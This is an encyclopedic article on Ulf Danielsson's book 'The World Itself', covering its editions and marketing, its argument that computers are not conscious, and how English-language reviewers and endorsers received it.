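# Ulf Danielsson's "The World Itself" in English: its case against conscious machines and how it was received

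## The book and its English edition

*The World Itself: Consciousness and the Everything of Physics* is a short work of popular science and philosophy by the Swedish theoretical physicist Ulf Danielsson. Bellevue Literary Press, a New York publisher, published it in 2023, three years after the Swedish original. It was Danielsson's first book in English. He argues that living beings are not machines, that mathematics exists only in our heads, and that computers neither think nor have consciousness. He uses "the world itself" to mean reality as it is, as opposed to any description of it. There is little public record of the book's reception among English-language readers, mostly short reviews and a few interviews.

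### The author

Danielsson took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Princeton in 1992 and became a professor at Uppsala University in 2000, according to Uppsala University's *The professor of physics with an aptitude for popular education* (2022). He was still at Uppsala in March 2026, when Björkman reported in *Asteroid named after Uppsala physicist* (2026) that an asteroid between Mars and Jupiter is now named 15308 Ulfdanielsson.

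His research is on string theory and dark energy. According to string theory, the smallest constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings. Physicists hope the theory will reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, but it has no experimental support so far, as Danielsson acknowledged in Uppsala University's *Picture of universe getting clearer* (2025). Dark energy makes the universe expand faster and faster and makes up about 70 per cent of it, but nobody knows what it is. Work on either subject consists largely of building mathematical models, so Danielsson earns his living by mathematics, though he criticises people in the book for mistaking it for reality. He points this out on the first page of the main text, which was published in German as *Die Welt an sich* (2022) a year before it came out in English.

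Danielsson was new to American and British readers, but he was well known in Sweden long before the book, and Swedes had been reading him for two decades. He appears regularly on Swedish radio and television, and in 2018 he performed a history of the universe at the Royal Dramatic Theatre in Stockholm. Nordin Agency, which sells the foreign rights to his work, lists four earlier popular books, beginning with *Stars and Apples That Fall* (2003), which was translated into German, Norwegian and Dutch. He won the Disa Prize for popular science in 2005, joined the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in 2009 and presented the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2020.

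### From *Världen själv* to *The World Itself*

The publisher Fri Tanke released *Världen själv* in April 2020, according to Nordin Agency's page for *The World Itself*. *Swedish Contemporary Nonfiction*, a Swedish Arts Council brochure promoting Swedish authors to foreign publishers, lists the year as 2021. The earlier date is correct because the copyright page of the German edition lists 2020, and the philosopher Lars Bergström (2020) reviewed the Swedish book in the journal *Filosofisk tidskrift* that year. The Swedish edition has 199 pages and consists of eight essays.

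Publishers in six countries bought the rights: Bellevue in the United States, Klett-Cotta in Germany, Einaudi in Italy, Guerra e Paz in Portugal, East-Asia Publishing in Korea and Liaoning Wanrong in China. Klett-Cotta's edition came out in 2022, before the English one. Einaudi's edition, *Il mondo in sé*, followed in 2023, with a preface by Claudio Bartocci and an Italian subtitle nearly the same as the American one.

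Bellevue published the paperback of *The World Itself* on 21 February 2023, at 176 pages and $18.99, according to the distributor Ingram Academic. It went on sale in Britain on 6 April, according to The Portobello Bookshop. Dreamscape Media released an audiobook on 11 April. AudiobooksNow lists Pete Cross as the reader and the running time as five and a half hours. Erika Goldman edited the book at Bellevue, and Steven White of Nordin Agency was the agent.

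The foreword is by Carlos Fiolhais, a physicist at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, who asks readers not to confuse the world with human descriptions of it, since the descriptions can always improve. Some sellers list Fiolhais as editor or second author, but Bellevue Literary Press credits him only with the foreword on its page for *The World Itself*. Bellevue does not explain why the American edition of a Swedish book has a foreword by a Portuguese physicist. Fiolhais may have written it for the edition in Portugal, but this is a guess.

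It is unknown who translated the book into English. Bellevue, Ingram, The Portobello Bookshop and the Australian distributor NewSouth Books credit no translator in their listings for *The World Itself*. Klett-Cotta's German edition credits its translator, Susanne Dahmann, on the title page. Danielsson, who studied in the United States, may have produced the English text himself, or Bellevue may have left a translator out of its publicity.

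The gap matters a little to anyone relying on the exact English wording, because the versions differ in places. In the first chapter, Danielsson rejects both the immortal soul and its modern replacement, information. In the German text he dismisses them as wishful thinking or myth, and in the English as "wishful thinking and fairy tales", according to a quotation in *The World Itself by Ulf Danielsson*, Michael Messina's review for an Iowa atheist group. The last chapter's German title is a flat denial, "There is no free will", but Messina gives the English title as a question, "Does Free Will Exist". Neither difference changes the argument. The long sentence that opens the book, which includes the claim that computers cannot think, is the same in both languages.

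### How the publishers described it

Fri Tanke and Bellevue marketed the same book rather differently. The Swedish description, which the e-book and audiobook service BookBeat carries, does not mention computers. It opens by asking whether physics can explain people's inner experience of the world. It then says that Western science has a blind spot because its equations leave out the human body and senses, and ends this criticism with three slogans, all with exclamation marks: the universe is not mathematics, model and reality are different things, and living beings are not machines.

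The Gothenburg Book Fair's programme for September 2020, archived in Bokmässan's *Arkiv 2020*, lists a talk between Danielsson and the philosopher Martin Hägglund, author of *This Life*, about what a human being is and what a good society could be. Danielsson was to argue for the difference between model and reality.

Bellevue kept the book's theme but gave more emphasis to consciousness. It added a subtitle that puts consciousness first, while the Swedish edition had none. In its description, Bellevue first asks whether anyone can comprehend the universe before understanding the mind. It then promises that Danielsson "dismantles the arguments" of eminent scientists who take their models for reality and "equate the mind to a computer", and it also mentions free will. The German publisher took a third approach, beginning its description, also on BookBeat, with the protection of nature and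 the claim that people have lost their feeling for what nature is.

The table of contents suggests that the fashionable subject in Bellevue's description, computers and consciousness, was already a substantial part of this book about physics. The three Swedish slogans are the titles of chapters two, three and four. Chapter five covers computers and consciousness, and in the German edition it is the longest chapter, at 52 pages, or about a quarter of the text. The American description restored this subject, which the Swedish one had omitted. The book trade still had little reason to file the book under artificial intelligence, because Ingram's subject categories for it range from quantum theory and cosmology to free will and the philosophy of mathematics, with none for AI or the philosophy of mind.

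Bellevue also drew up a publicity plan, which The Portobello Bookshop reproduces in its listing. The publisher planned to mail a "significant" number of bound proofs to media, booksellers and librarians, send out additional digital copies, and run campaigns in the national press, on public radio and online. It also planned giveaways on LibraryThing, a website where readers catalogue their books, and a virtual tour of the United States and Canada, with dates to be announced. Molly Mikolowski of the publicity firm A Literary Light was to support the campaign.

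These plans were written for the trade before publication, and only some of them can be confirmed. LibraryThing's *Vorab-Rezensenten* page shows that it offered advance copies in a round that closed on 25 January 2023. Proofs must have gone out by autumn 2022, because Publishers Weekly's review of *The World Itself* (2022) is dated 10 November. Separately from the plan, Christer Sturmark of Fri Tanke recommended the book to Messina before it appeared, during a conversation about one of Sturmark's own books.

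### The ideas behind the argument

Danielsson writes for general readers, but the case against conscious machines rests on a handful of philosophical positions, most of which he rejects.

A *model* is a description of part of the world, such as an equation or a simulation. *Camus e la meccanica quantistica*, Margoni's (2024) review of the Italian edition, illustrates the idea with a billiard ball. A physicist who wants to know where the ball will roll treats it as a point with no size, which works because the ball's real size hardly matters for this purpose. Few people would confuse the point with the ball, but Danielsson worries that physicists do make this kind of mistake with grander and more successful models. He counts the laws of nature among these models. In his view, there are no laws in nature itself, only regular behaviour that people sum up in laws.

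*Consciousness* here means having experiences. A thermostat registers that a room is cold, but presumably does not feel the cold as a person would. Consciousness is different from intelligence, so a program's ability to beat every human player at chess does not settle whether it experiences anything. Danielsson denies computers both thought and consciousness, but a reader could accept one denial without the other. He disagrees both with those who call human consciousness an illusion and with those who place it beyond the reach of physics. He considers it a physical phenomenon, as real as any other, that present-day physics cannot yet describe.

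*Dualism* is the view that mind and matter are two different kinds of thing. Its best-known defender is the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes, who held that animals are only machines, while humans also have a soul. Danielsson takes his account of the origin of dualism from the German philosopher Hans Jonas. On this account, early peoples saw life everywhere, in the wind, the sea and perhaps the planets, and death puzzled them. Then astronomers found that nearly all of the universe is dead matter, and life became the puzzle. Dualism offered an answer by treating the body as dead matter, an ingenious machine steered by a soul that belonged somewhere else.

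The arrangement also suited science, since researchers could picture themselves outside the world, looking in. Darwin's theory of evolution undermined it. If humans descend from other animals by small steps, it is hard to say at which step a soul arrived. One response is to deny the soul and hold that people are also just machines, and that the inner self is an illusion. Danielsson thinks this is incoherent, because an illusion needs somebody to be deceived by it. He would rather give up the idea that matter is dead and machine-like.

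*Platonism about mathematics* is the view that mathematical objects such as numbers exist independently of minds and matter. Platonists think that mathematicians discover facts about these objects, and that seven was prime before anyone noticed. One argument for the view is that there are infinitely many numbers but, as Bergström points out, only finitely many cells in a brain, so it is not obvious how all the numbers could fit inside one. Danielsson nevertheless holds that mathematics exists only in brains, and he compares belief in a separate mathematical realm to belief in God. His main opponent is the Swedish physicist Max Tegmark, who goes further than most Platonists and argues in *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014) that the physical world is itself a mathematical structure.

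The position that bears most directly on machines is *computational functionalism*, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. It draws on what philosophers call *substrate independence*, the fact that a process such as a computation is the same regardless of the material that carries it out. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add 17 and 25, and the sum is the same whether it is done with beads or transistors. Functionalists think minds are like this too. Bergström describes a closely related idea, the computational theory of mind, which holds that the brain does nothing but compute, as a computer does. Functionalists add that anything else running the same computation would also be conscious, whatever it is made of.

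If that is right, a sufficiently accurate copy of a person's brain processes could in principle go on living in a computer. Danielsson treats the hope of such uploading as a modern form of dualism, with information in place of the soul. Functionalists can reject the comparison, because they hold that a computation always has to run on something physical and deny only that it must be flesh and blood.

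## The argument that computers are not conscious

Danielsson begins the book by offering to share a secret, which he states as six claims in one sentence: living beings are not machines, mathematics does not exist outside people's heads, the world is real and not a simulation, computers cannot think, consciousness is not an illusion, and the will is not free. Chapters two to five and chapter eight defend these claims one or two at a time.

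Danielsson rejects the soul but also denies that computers are conscious, which is an unusual combination. If people are only matter and have experiences, then some other arrangement of matter, such as a machine, might have them too. Danielsson has to explain why this reasoning does not apply to computers.

Danielsson states most of his case briefly in the first chapter, which Klett-Cotta offers as a sample of the German edition. Fri Tanke's sample of the Swedish original has the opening pages. Messina gives the fullest account in English of the later chapters, going through the book chapter by chapter with long quotations. One reader on Goodreads reports that Danielsson translated the book himself, which would make the English wording his own.

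### From matter to meaning

Danielsson does not set out numbered premises, but his argument comes down to five steps:

1. Only matter exists, so consciousness belongs to bodies.
2. Mathematics, laws of nature and information are descriptions that brains make of matter.
3. Symbols have meaning only when an embodied mind connects them to the world.
4. A program is a set of symbols, so it has no meaning or awareness of its own.
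5. The hope of uploading a mind to a computer is therefore dualism in a new form.

Danielsson interprets the claim that only matter exists broadly. He defines physics as the study of the world itself in all its aspects, so it has to cover consciousness too. He thinks an unbroken line must run from the hot plasma of the Big Bang to the human mind, and that physics must be able to describe all of it. In *Kommentar till en recension* (2020), his reply to Bergström's review, he explained that "everything is physics" means that everything is nature, not that everything is atoms. Light is not made of atoms, dark matter probably isn't either, and he expects physicists to find many entirely new phenomena. His view rules out an immaterial soul but leaves open which material things can be conscious.

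Danielsson uses a falling apple to explain the difference between nature and descriptions of it. Newton said that a force pulls the apple down. Einstein said that what people take for a force is the curvature of space and time. The apple fell the same way before and after Einstein, and only the description improved. "Nature does not need physics or mathematics to calculate how an apple falls," he writes, in a passage Messina quotes. A reader on Goodreads recalls a harder example from the book, an atom of the metal thulium. Its 69 electrons are so entangled that the equation describing them is hard to solve even with the fastest computers, yet every thulium atom simply behaves as it does. According to Bergström, Danielsson also points out that a footballer can score without doing any mathematics.

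In his view, the same is true of the laws of nature. Newton's law of gravity fails near a black hole, where physicists have to use Einstein's theory instead, so Danielsson concludes that Newton's law was always a flawed model. He does not accept that the "real" laws are the regularities behind the models, because to identify any regularity, somebody must first choose what to measure and how, and that is already the start of a model.

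Information is the case that matters most for computers. Danielsson notes that people have long compared the universe to the technology of their day, first a clockwork and now a computer. Some go further and say that it consists of information, so that a person's thoughts could be written out in ones and zeros. If information is only a description, a complete record of somebody's brain would still be only a description of it. In Uppsala University's interview about ChatGPT, *Ulf Danielsson* (2023), he complained of a wider movement that confuses models and simulations with reality and assumes that a program could fully represent human thinking. Tegmark would not accept this distinction between a description and the thing it describes. His endorsement on Bellevue's page calls his own views "diametrically opposite" to Danielsson's.

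In the fourth chapter, Danielsson draws on his own work to explain how a description comes to be about anything. Theoretical physicists manipulate symbols according to formal rules, and he says the symbols have no meaning until a researcher connects them to selected features of the real world. He says no external link between mathematics and the universe makes this connection. "The connection is always made in a brain of flesh and blood," he writes, again as quoted by Messina. In the first chapter, he claims more generally that there can be no mathematics, language, symbols or meaning without a physical body.

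Words are a simpler example. In Danielsson's comparison, as a Portuguese reader on Goodreads summarises it, someone who hears the word for "dog" in an unfamiliar language cannot tell from the sound what it means. Speakers gave the word its meaning, and the listener has to learn it from them or from how they use the word around dogs.

Danielsson also draws on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The real numbers are too numerous to list as first, second, third and so on. Yet any axioms for them written in first-order logic, the usual formal language, are also true of some collection that can be listed this way, so the axioms alone do not determine what they describe. A physicist who reviewed the book on Goodreads says that Danielsson extends this result to ordinary language, and objects that the theorem covers only formal systems. The objection is sound, so the theorem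 offers only an analogy for ordinary language, not a proof. The reviewer also says that Danielsson promises to use the theorem against conscious computers but never does.

### From meaning to machines

Danielsson then applies this view of symbols to programs. Inside a computer, the pattern 01000001 can stand for the number 65 or the letter A. Which one it stands for depends on how the rest of the system treats the pattern, not on the pattern itself. Danielsson would add that this treatment means something only to the people who built the system and use it. In his view, a longer program has more symbols but is no closer to knowing what any of them stand for.

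This is close to the best-known argument against thinking machines, the American philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), which Danielsson discusses in his chapter on computers. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers so good that the people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote them. The person still understands no Chinese. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes the thought experiment to show that a system could sound just like a conscious being with "no semantic understanding and no inner experience". Searle's story was mainly about understanding, however, and the lack of experience is a further claim. Danielsson needs both claims because his conclusion is about awareness as well as meaning.

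Danielsson is also unimpressed by the Turing test, which a computer passes if it can converse well enough to convince a person that it is human. According to Bergström, Danielsson says that a pass would show that a program can behave intelligently, which is different from having experiences. He imagines a future test in which the examiner asks the computer whether it is conscious and it answers emphatically that it is not. He also objects that supporters of the computational theory of mind do not explain how computing could give rise to experience, and that the theory makes no testable predictions.

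Danielsson gives a separate argument from physics in his reply to Bergström, who had found no argument in the book that machines cannot be conscious. He writes that engineers fully understand the physics by which present-day machines work, and that it leaves no room for anything like consciousness, however complicated the machines become. He compares the belief that a sufficiently complicated pocket calculator would become conscious to a belief in ghosts. Living things are different, he argues, because some of them are observed to be conscious and nobody can yet explain this. He infers that organisms contain natural phenomena that physicists have not discovered.

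In the reply, Danielsson also makes clear that his denial covers machines built with current technology, "regardless of how complicated" they become (translated from the Swedish). He considers it quite possible that people will one day manipulate biological phenomena, including consciousness, and combine them with other technology, even without understanding how they work. His claim is therefore narrower than "computers cannot think" suggests, because it leaves open the possibility that a future device that is partly alive could be conscious.

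If a program has no awareness, copying somebody's brain into one would not transfer the person. Danielsson therefore considers the hope of uploading minds a form of dualism. A reader on Goodreads quotes a Swedish line in which he compares the distinction between hardware and software to the old one between body and soul. Danielsson likewise treats the idea that the world is a simulation as a belief in a supernatural world behind this one.

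Danielsson also thinks that a mind that could last forever in a computer would lose something. He takes this from Hägglund's account of Augustine, the early Christian thinker, who was torn between love of the passing world and the promise of eternal heaven. According to Hägglund, things matter only when something is at stake, and in eternity nothing is. Danielsson sees the dream of storing the world in a computer as a modern version of that heaven. "Meaning" here refers to how a life matters to the person living it, rather than how a word stands for a thing. Danielsson believes that both kinds of meaning depend on a mortal body, but his case about programs rests mainly on the second.

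### DNA, games and the octopus

Someone might object that life is itself a kind of program, because genes look like code. The second chapter begins with this comparison. Danielsson recalls a conversation with the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose image of the "selfish gene" presents organisms as vehicles that genes use to copy themselves. If a gene is just information, the DNA molecule is only one way of storing it, and a living body starts to look like a machine for running a text.

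Danielsson objects that the DNA text is useless without something that can read it, and that it is probably incomplete. A cell has to use each stretch of DNA at the right time, and Messina quotes him as saying that the knowledge of when to do so is not necessarily in the sequence. Publishers Weekly quotes him as saying that DNA, unlike machine code, has "no clear boundary" between the code and what interprets it. A computer's processor is finished before any program is loaded, and the same program will run on millions of identical processors. In a cell, the molecules that read DNA are made according to instructions in the DNA, which earlier molecules of the same kind had to read, so it is much harder to say where the software ends and the hardware begins. This is a good reason to doubt that an organism is a computer running a program, but it does not show that consciousness requires such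 an arrangement.

The fifth chapter, on computers, starts with games. Computers have long beaten the best human players at chess, and more recently at Go, an East Asian board game with far more possible positions. Readers on Goodreads say Danielsson wrote a chess program as a boy. He uses the games to distinguish skill from conscious experience. In 2023 he told Uppsala University that AI works best on well-defined problems with clear rules and does badly when much is left open. That judgement is now out of date, because AI systems have become much better at open-ended work. His denial that computers are conscious does not depend on it, since he never claimed that enough skill would produce conscious experience.

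Danielsson suggests starting with the body, rather than intelligence, when looking for a self. He argues that even a baby, which can move but cannot speak or calculate, has some sense of self. He writes that "a more fruitful starting point for a discussion of consciousness may be movement". The PopMatters reviewer, who quotes this passage in *We Can Only Imagine*, objects that paralysed people are conscious too. Danielsson offers movement only as a starting point and does not say that everything that moves is conscious. The suggestion fits his view that consciousness evolved because it helps animals survive, since an animal that moves has to keep track of its own body and what is around it.

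Danielsson's most vivid case is the octopus, in chapter seven. He credits it with about the intelligence of a cat, although the last common ancestor of the two lived a very long time ago. Thinking matter therefore evolved in two quite different ways. Humans think mainly with their brains, while an octopus thinks with its whole body. An octopus also shows its state of mind through the changing colours of its skin. Biologists have long believed that octopuses are colour-blind, and they do not know how the animals read these signals.

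For Danielsson, a creature's picture of the world depends on the kind of body it has. Margoni quotes the Italian edition's remark that people are nothing but their organic bodies, and adds that the physics of an octopus would differ from human physics as much as its body and senses do. Danielsson calls the models of octopuses, mussels and bats true in their own way. He even asks what it is like to be a forest, because plants process a great deal of information and their underground networks are extremely complex. This is surprising, because a reader may ask why the same reasoning doesn't apply to computers, and he has to answer that the forest is alive.

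### What cannot be computed

In chapter six, "Not Everything Can Be Computed", Danielsson looks for something organisms do that computers cannot. A problem is *non-computable* if no step-by-step procedure can solve it in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, while others run for ever, such as one that counts upwards without limit. The problem is to write a program that can determine, for any program and input, whether that program will finish.

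If somebody wrote such a tester, a programmer could use it to build another program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and runs the tester to check whether that program would finish if it were given its own text as input. If the result is yes, Contrary runs for ever; otherwise it stops at once. So when Contrary is given its own text, it runs for ever if the tester's result is that it will finish, and it finishes if the result is that it will run for ever. The tester is wrong in both cases, so a tester that is always right cannot exist.

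Computers carry out step-by-step procedures, so if living things did something non-computable, no program could fully reproduce it, however fast the machine. Many scientists assume that a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical process. According to Behrooz Parhami's review on Goodreads, Danielsson thinks people have no right to impose this limit on the universe.

Danielsson turns to the American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and his book *Life Itself* (1991) for a possible example. Rosen held that organisms predict what will happen and act on the prediction. A tree that sheds its leaves as the days shorten, before the first frost, behaves as though it had a model of the coming winter. Danielsson writes that Rosen thought the secret of life lay in this ability.

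Rosen's claim is stronger than the word "anticipate" suggests, since a chess program also chooses its move according to what it expects to follow. He defined a mechanism as a system for which a computer could simulate every model, and argued that organisms are not mechanisms because the processes that maintain an organism are products of the organism. Other researchers dispute his proof. In the passage Messina quotes, Danielsson writes only that "if" Rosen is right, organisms are examples of non-computable mathematics at work. He then asks how anything new could enter a world made of atoms and empty space. Readers on Goodreads say that his answer is strong emergence, the idea that a whole can have effects that the laws governing its parts do not explain.

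The same chapter has a puzzle that can easily give the wrong impression. Danielsson's colleagues meet once a week to solve a mathematical problem that one of them has set. When the American writer and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter visited, they asked him for one, and he wrote an equation on the blackboard. Messina prints it with the brackets in the wrong places. It should read:

a/(b+c) + b/(a+c) + c/(a+b) = 4

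The task is to find positive whole numbers a, b and c that make the equation true. The numbers in the smallest solution have 81, 80 and 79 digits, even though the problem looks like school algebra.

The puzzle is easy if negative numbers are allowed. The numbers 4, −1 and 11 work, because 4/10 − 1/15 + 11/3 = 4. To get from there to a positive solution, first multiply out the fractions:

a³ + b³ + c³ − 3(a²b + a²c + ab² + b²c + ac² + bc²) − 5abc = 0

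Doubling all three numbers doesn't change whether they solve the equation, so only their ratios matter. Each set of ratios that works is a point on a curve, of a type called an elliptic curve. A straight line through two points that correspond to whole-number solutions meets the curve at a third such point. If only one point is known, the tangent there can be used to find another. Starting from 4, −1 and 11, this method produces a series of solutions, and the ninth is the first in which all three numbers are positive. The number of digits grows roughly with the square of the position in the series, and nine squared is 81, which is why the answer is so long.

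A computer following this method finds the answer in a fraction of a second. One that tried every combination in order of size would take far longer than the age of the universe, but would eventually find it. Hofstadter's puzzle is therefore difficult but computable. It has only a distant connection with non-computability. In 1970 the Russian mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can decide, for every equation of this general type, whether it has a whole-number solution. His result concerns the whole family of equations, so a single equation with a known answer cannot illustrate it.

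The chapter gives Danielsson another possible reason to think that organisms differ from computers, but only if Rosen is right, and his main argument does not need it. That argument depends most on the claims that symbols have meaning only through an embodied mind and that a program, being a set of symbols, has neither meaning nor awareness of its own. It depends little on the claim that only matter exists, because computers are matter too, or on the claim that the laws of nature are human descriptions, which someone who believes in conscious machines could accept.

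## What reviewers, endorsers and interviewers made of it

English-language reviewers mostly liked *The World Itself* but paid little attention to its argument about computers. Some repeated the conclusion that computers do not think, and others left it out. As far as the record shows, none connected that conclusion to Danielsson's account of how symbols get their meaning, which is the main support for it.

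### The trade reviews

Trade reviews are short notices that help booksellers and librarians decide what to order, and most appear before the book does. The earliest one with a known date appeared in Publishers Weekly on 10 November 2022. The reviewer opened with three of Danielsson's claims: the world is not a simulation, "computers don't think", and there is no free will. The reviewer then says little about computers beyond mentioning his contrast between DNA and machine code, and gives more space to the multiverse. Danielsson suggests that matter in other parts of it might behave so differently that a visitor's atoms would fall apart. The reviewer also reports his view that some researchers see beauty in mathematics only because human minds are limited, and that a superior intellect would find the same theorems as trivial as basic arithmetic.

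The reviewer found these reflections "stimulating" but warned that general readers would probably struggle with the abstract discussions. Bellevue quotes the praise on its website but replaces the warning with an ellipsis.

Kirkus Reviews gave the book a star, its mark for books of exceptional merit. The reviewer called it "a closely reasoned critique" of competing philosophies and dealt with machines in one sentence, "Computers do not think." It appears in a list of Danielsson's conclusions, just before the conclusion that free will and determinism are both illusions. The reviewer had already called the argument persuasive and clearly approves of the list, but gives no reasons for anything on it.

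According to Bellevue, Library Journal also gave the book a starred review. Its reviewer called it an excellent addition to any science collection and praised the range of subjects, the suggestions for further reading and the closing chapter on free will. The review does not mention computers or machines.

The three reviewers disagreed about how hard the book is. Library Journal's reviewer thought it approachable for people without a strong background in science or mathematics, and the Kirkus reviewer wrote that popular science hardly gets more comprehensible. A bookseller in Spokane, whom Bellevue also quotes, found it "highly accessible AND funny". The Publishers Weekly reviewer found it harder, and readers with little patience for set theory and mathematical logic, which the book does go into, may agree.

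OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twenty days after the Publishers Weekly review and twelve weeks before the book went on sale. The first reviewer singled out "computers don't think" before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, and Danielsson had written the sentence more than two years before that. By the time American readers could buy the book, the subject was in the news every day, but only one of the later reviewers commented on this.

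### The objections in PopMatters

That reviewer wrote for PopMatters, an online magazine of cultural criticism, and gave the book seven out of ten. The review is undated, but its reading list includes a newspaper article from 11 June 2023, so the review was probably published at least six months after ChatGPT was released. It is the most critical review in English.

The reviewer says that Danielsson highlights questions about artificial intelligence, such as whether people should conclude, now that AI can converse in an increasingly human way, that chatbots may become sentient and deserve respect and rights. The reading list also has an article featuring the philosopher Nick Bostrom on whether AI sentience could be a matter of degree. But the reviewer never reports Danielsson's own answer, although his fifth chapter is titled "Computers Are Not Conscious". Someone who had read only the review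 would think that he had left the question open.

The reviewer's broadest complaint is that Danielsson tends to declare other thinkers wrong, or their positions "crazy" or "nonsense", without showing why. The Kirkus reviewer, by contrast, found him "never less than evenhanded". But Bergström had already made the same complaint, in more detail, about the Swedish edition's discussion of computers. He followed Danielsson through 25 pages on Descartes, Searle, Turing and others, and found that their only conclusion was that physics cannot yet explain how consciousness arises. Bergström found this disappointing, and pointed out that the conclusion is compatible with some machines being conscious, at least in the future.

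Bergström also objected to some of the smaller steps. Danielsson hints that a computer would have trouble following a discussion of what it is like to be conscious. He suggests the same of a zombie, the philosophers' term for a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. Bergström replied that whether a computer could follow the discussion depends entirely on its programming. Chatbots have since proved him right, because they discuss consciousness fluently whether or not they are conscious. He was also unimpressed by Danielsson's imagined Turing test, in which the computer denies being conscious. He wrote that a programmer could already make a computer answer "no" and that this would prove nothing.

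Danielsson can fairly answer that he does have arguments. The book contains one about symbols and meaning, and his reply to Bergström contains another, based on engineers' full understanding of present-day machines. The PopMatters reviewer probably hadn't seen the reply, which Danielsson published in a Swedish journal. However, knowing how every part of a machine works rules out consciousness only if consciousness would need some extra physical ingredient, and those who believe in conscious machines deny that it would.

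#### Descartes and Dennett

The reviewer also thinks Danielsson misreads two philosophers. Danielsson says Descartes based his dualism on being able to imagine a consciousness outside the body, and objects that imagining something does not make it true. The reviewer replies that Descartes was looking for one thing he could not doubt, and found it in the fact that he was thinking, which proved that he existed.

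This is a good summary of "I think, therefore I am", but Danielsson is attacking a different argument. Descartes's existence as a thinker does not show that he could exist without a body. To show that, Descartes argued in his *Meditations* (1641) that he could clearly conceive of his mind without his body, that God could bring about whatever he clearly conceived, and that the two must therefore be distinct. The French theologian Antoine Arnauld objected at the time that a beginner in geometry can be sure that a triangle has a right angle and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem, even though no such triangle could exist for which the theorem was false. Danielsson's objection is a looser version of Arnauld's. It is too loose, because Descartes distinguished clear conception from mere imagination, but it does address the argument for a separate mind. Danielsson does not dispute the part of Descartes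 that the reviewer defends. According to Bergström, Danielsson establishes his own consciousness in much the same way, by looking inward.

The other philosopher is Daniel Dennett, an American whom Danielsson discusses at length. The reviewer says Danielsson wrongly dismisses Dennett as believing that consciousness is "merely an illusion", when Dennett thought it consists of real sensations produced by a complex, working brain. Both descriptions are a little off. Dennett did call consciousness a "user illusion", like the folders on a computer screen, which help the user but look nothing like what happens inside the machine. In 2016 he also published an article defending a position called illusionism. But "merely" is unfair, because Dennett never denied that people are conscious. His claim was that consciousness is not what it seems to be from the inside, and in particular that experiences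 don't have private qualities that science cannot reach.

The reviewer makes a more serious mistake in saying that Dennett and Danielsson both tie consciousness to the brain. In the description of Dennett's view that the reviewer quotes, consciousness arises from "any sufficiently complex information processing", which could take place in a computer. Dennett did believe that a machine could in principle be conscious. Whether consciousness is tied to the brain is the two men's sharpest disagreement about machines.

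#### Movement and the definition of physics

There are two counterexamples to Danielsson's suggestion that a discussion of consciousness might start from movement. A paralysed person is conscious but cannot move, so movement is not necessary for consciousness. Some people argue that a worm, which can move, is not conscious; if so, movement is not enough for consciousness either.

That objection would defeat a test for consciousness, but Danielsson offered movement only as a starting point. He could add that paralysed people descend from animals that moved about for hundreds of millions of years. He also doesn't have to accept what the reviewer reports about worms, because he argues in the German edition that whatever makes people human probably existed in their ancestors too, perhaps in a weaker form. Robots and driverless cars, which the reviewer does not mention, would be a more troubling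 counterexample for him, since they also move and keep track of what is around them. If movement were the mark of consciousness, it would count in favour of some machines being conscious, so Danielsson has his own reason not to treat it that way.

Finally, the reviewer says that the central argument "flirts dangerously with being circular". Danielsson defines physics as the science of everything and then concludes that physics must include consciousness, which the definition already covered. The objection is correct as far as the word "physics" goes, since another field could be defined just as broadly and made to include consciousness in the same way.

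In his reply to Bergström, Danielsson explained that "everything is physics" means that everything is nature, which offers a way out of the circle. The slogan is more than a definition, because a dualist would dispute it. Danielsson also has separate reasons for it, such as the argument from evolution. In the same reply, he doubts that the mathematical methods of physics are much use in the humanities, so he is not proposing that physicists take over other subjects.

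Even if the argument is circular, that doesn't affect the claim about computers, which are as much a part of nature as brains are. The reviewer adds that Danielsson does not need to define consciousness, because his thesis is only that physics has to cover it. That may be true of the thesis about physics, but anyone who says that computers lack consciousness needs some idea of what consciousness requires, and a clearer account would have helped Danielsson here.

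Despite these objections, the reviewer recommends the book, mainly because it raises so many questions for people who are neither scientists nor philosophers. The reviewer also agrees with Danielsson about the laws of nature, but adds in brackets that Einstein later explained *why* the apple falls. Danielsson would not accept this, since he regards Einstein's theory as only a better description.

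### Messina and North of Oxford

Messina's review for the Iowa atheist group is the longest in English and one of the warmest. He covers all eight chapters but says little about the argument of the chapter on computers. According to Messina, Danielsson explains why computers "will never rival the human mind", however sophisticated they become. This blurs the distinction between ability and experience, because computers already beat people at chess, as Messina says in the next sentence. He tells readers to find out from the book what happened when a computer played Go and whether people might be programs in a simulation. He doesn't mention chatbots, although he was writing after the book came out in February 2023.

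Messina is more interested in religion. He quotes Danielsson's comparison of Platonism to belief in God and traces the dream of living for ever inside a computer to a worldview that is still basically religious. He also admires the pages on entropy, a measure of disorder that increases over time, because he often hears Christians bring it up in debates.

Christer Sturmark, who recommended the book to Messina, is the publisher and chief executive of Fri Tanke, according to Fri Tanke's *Is This Reality?* (2023). Messina describes Sturmark as an author and publisher but does not mention that Fri Tanke had published the book in Swedish. This is no reason to doubt that Messina liked the book, but he did not find it independently. Sturmark's interest in machine consciousness also extends beyond Danielsson's view. In May 2023 he moderated a public discussion in Stockholm about whether machines might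 "awaken" and become conscious, with a panel that included the philosopher David Chalmers but not Danielsson.

Bellevue also quotes a review in the online literary magazine North of Oxford. The reviewer called the book "engaging and varied" and wrote that books like it invite people to direct their curiosity in useful ways. The extract is too short to show what, if anything, the reviewer thought about conscious machines.

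### Endorsements

Endorsements are weaker evidence than reviews of what a book achieves, because publishers collect them to help sell it. Bellevue obtained endorsements from some well-known people, including Brian Greene, an American string theorist and popular writer. He called Danielsson "an insightful and patient guide" and wrote that there was "much I agree with and less that I don't". He did not say which parts he disagreed with, so his endorsement doesn't show whether he accepts the claim about computers.

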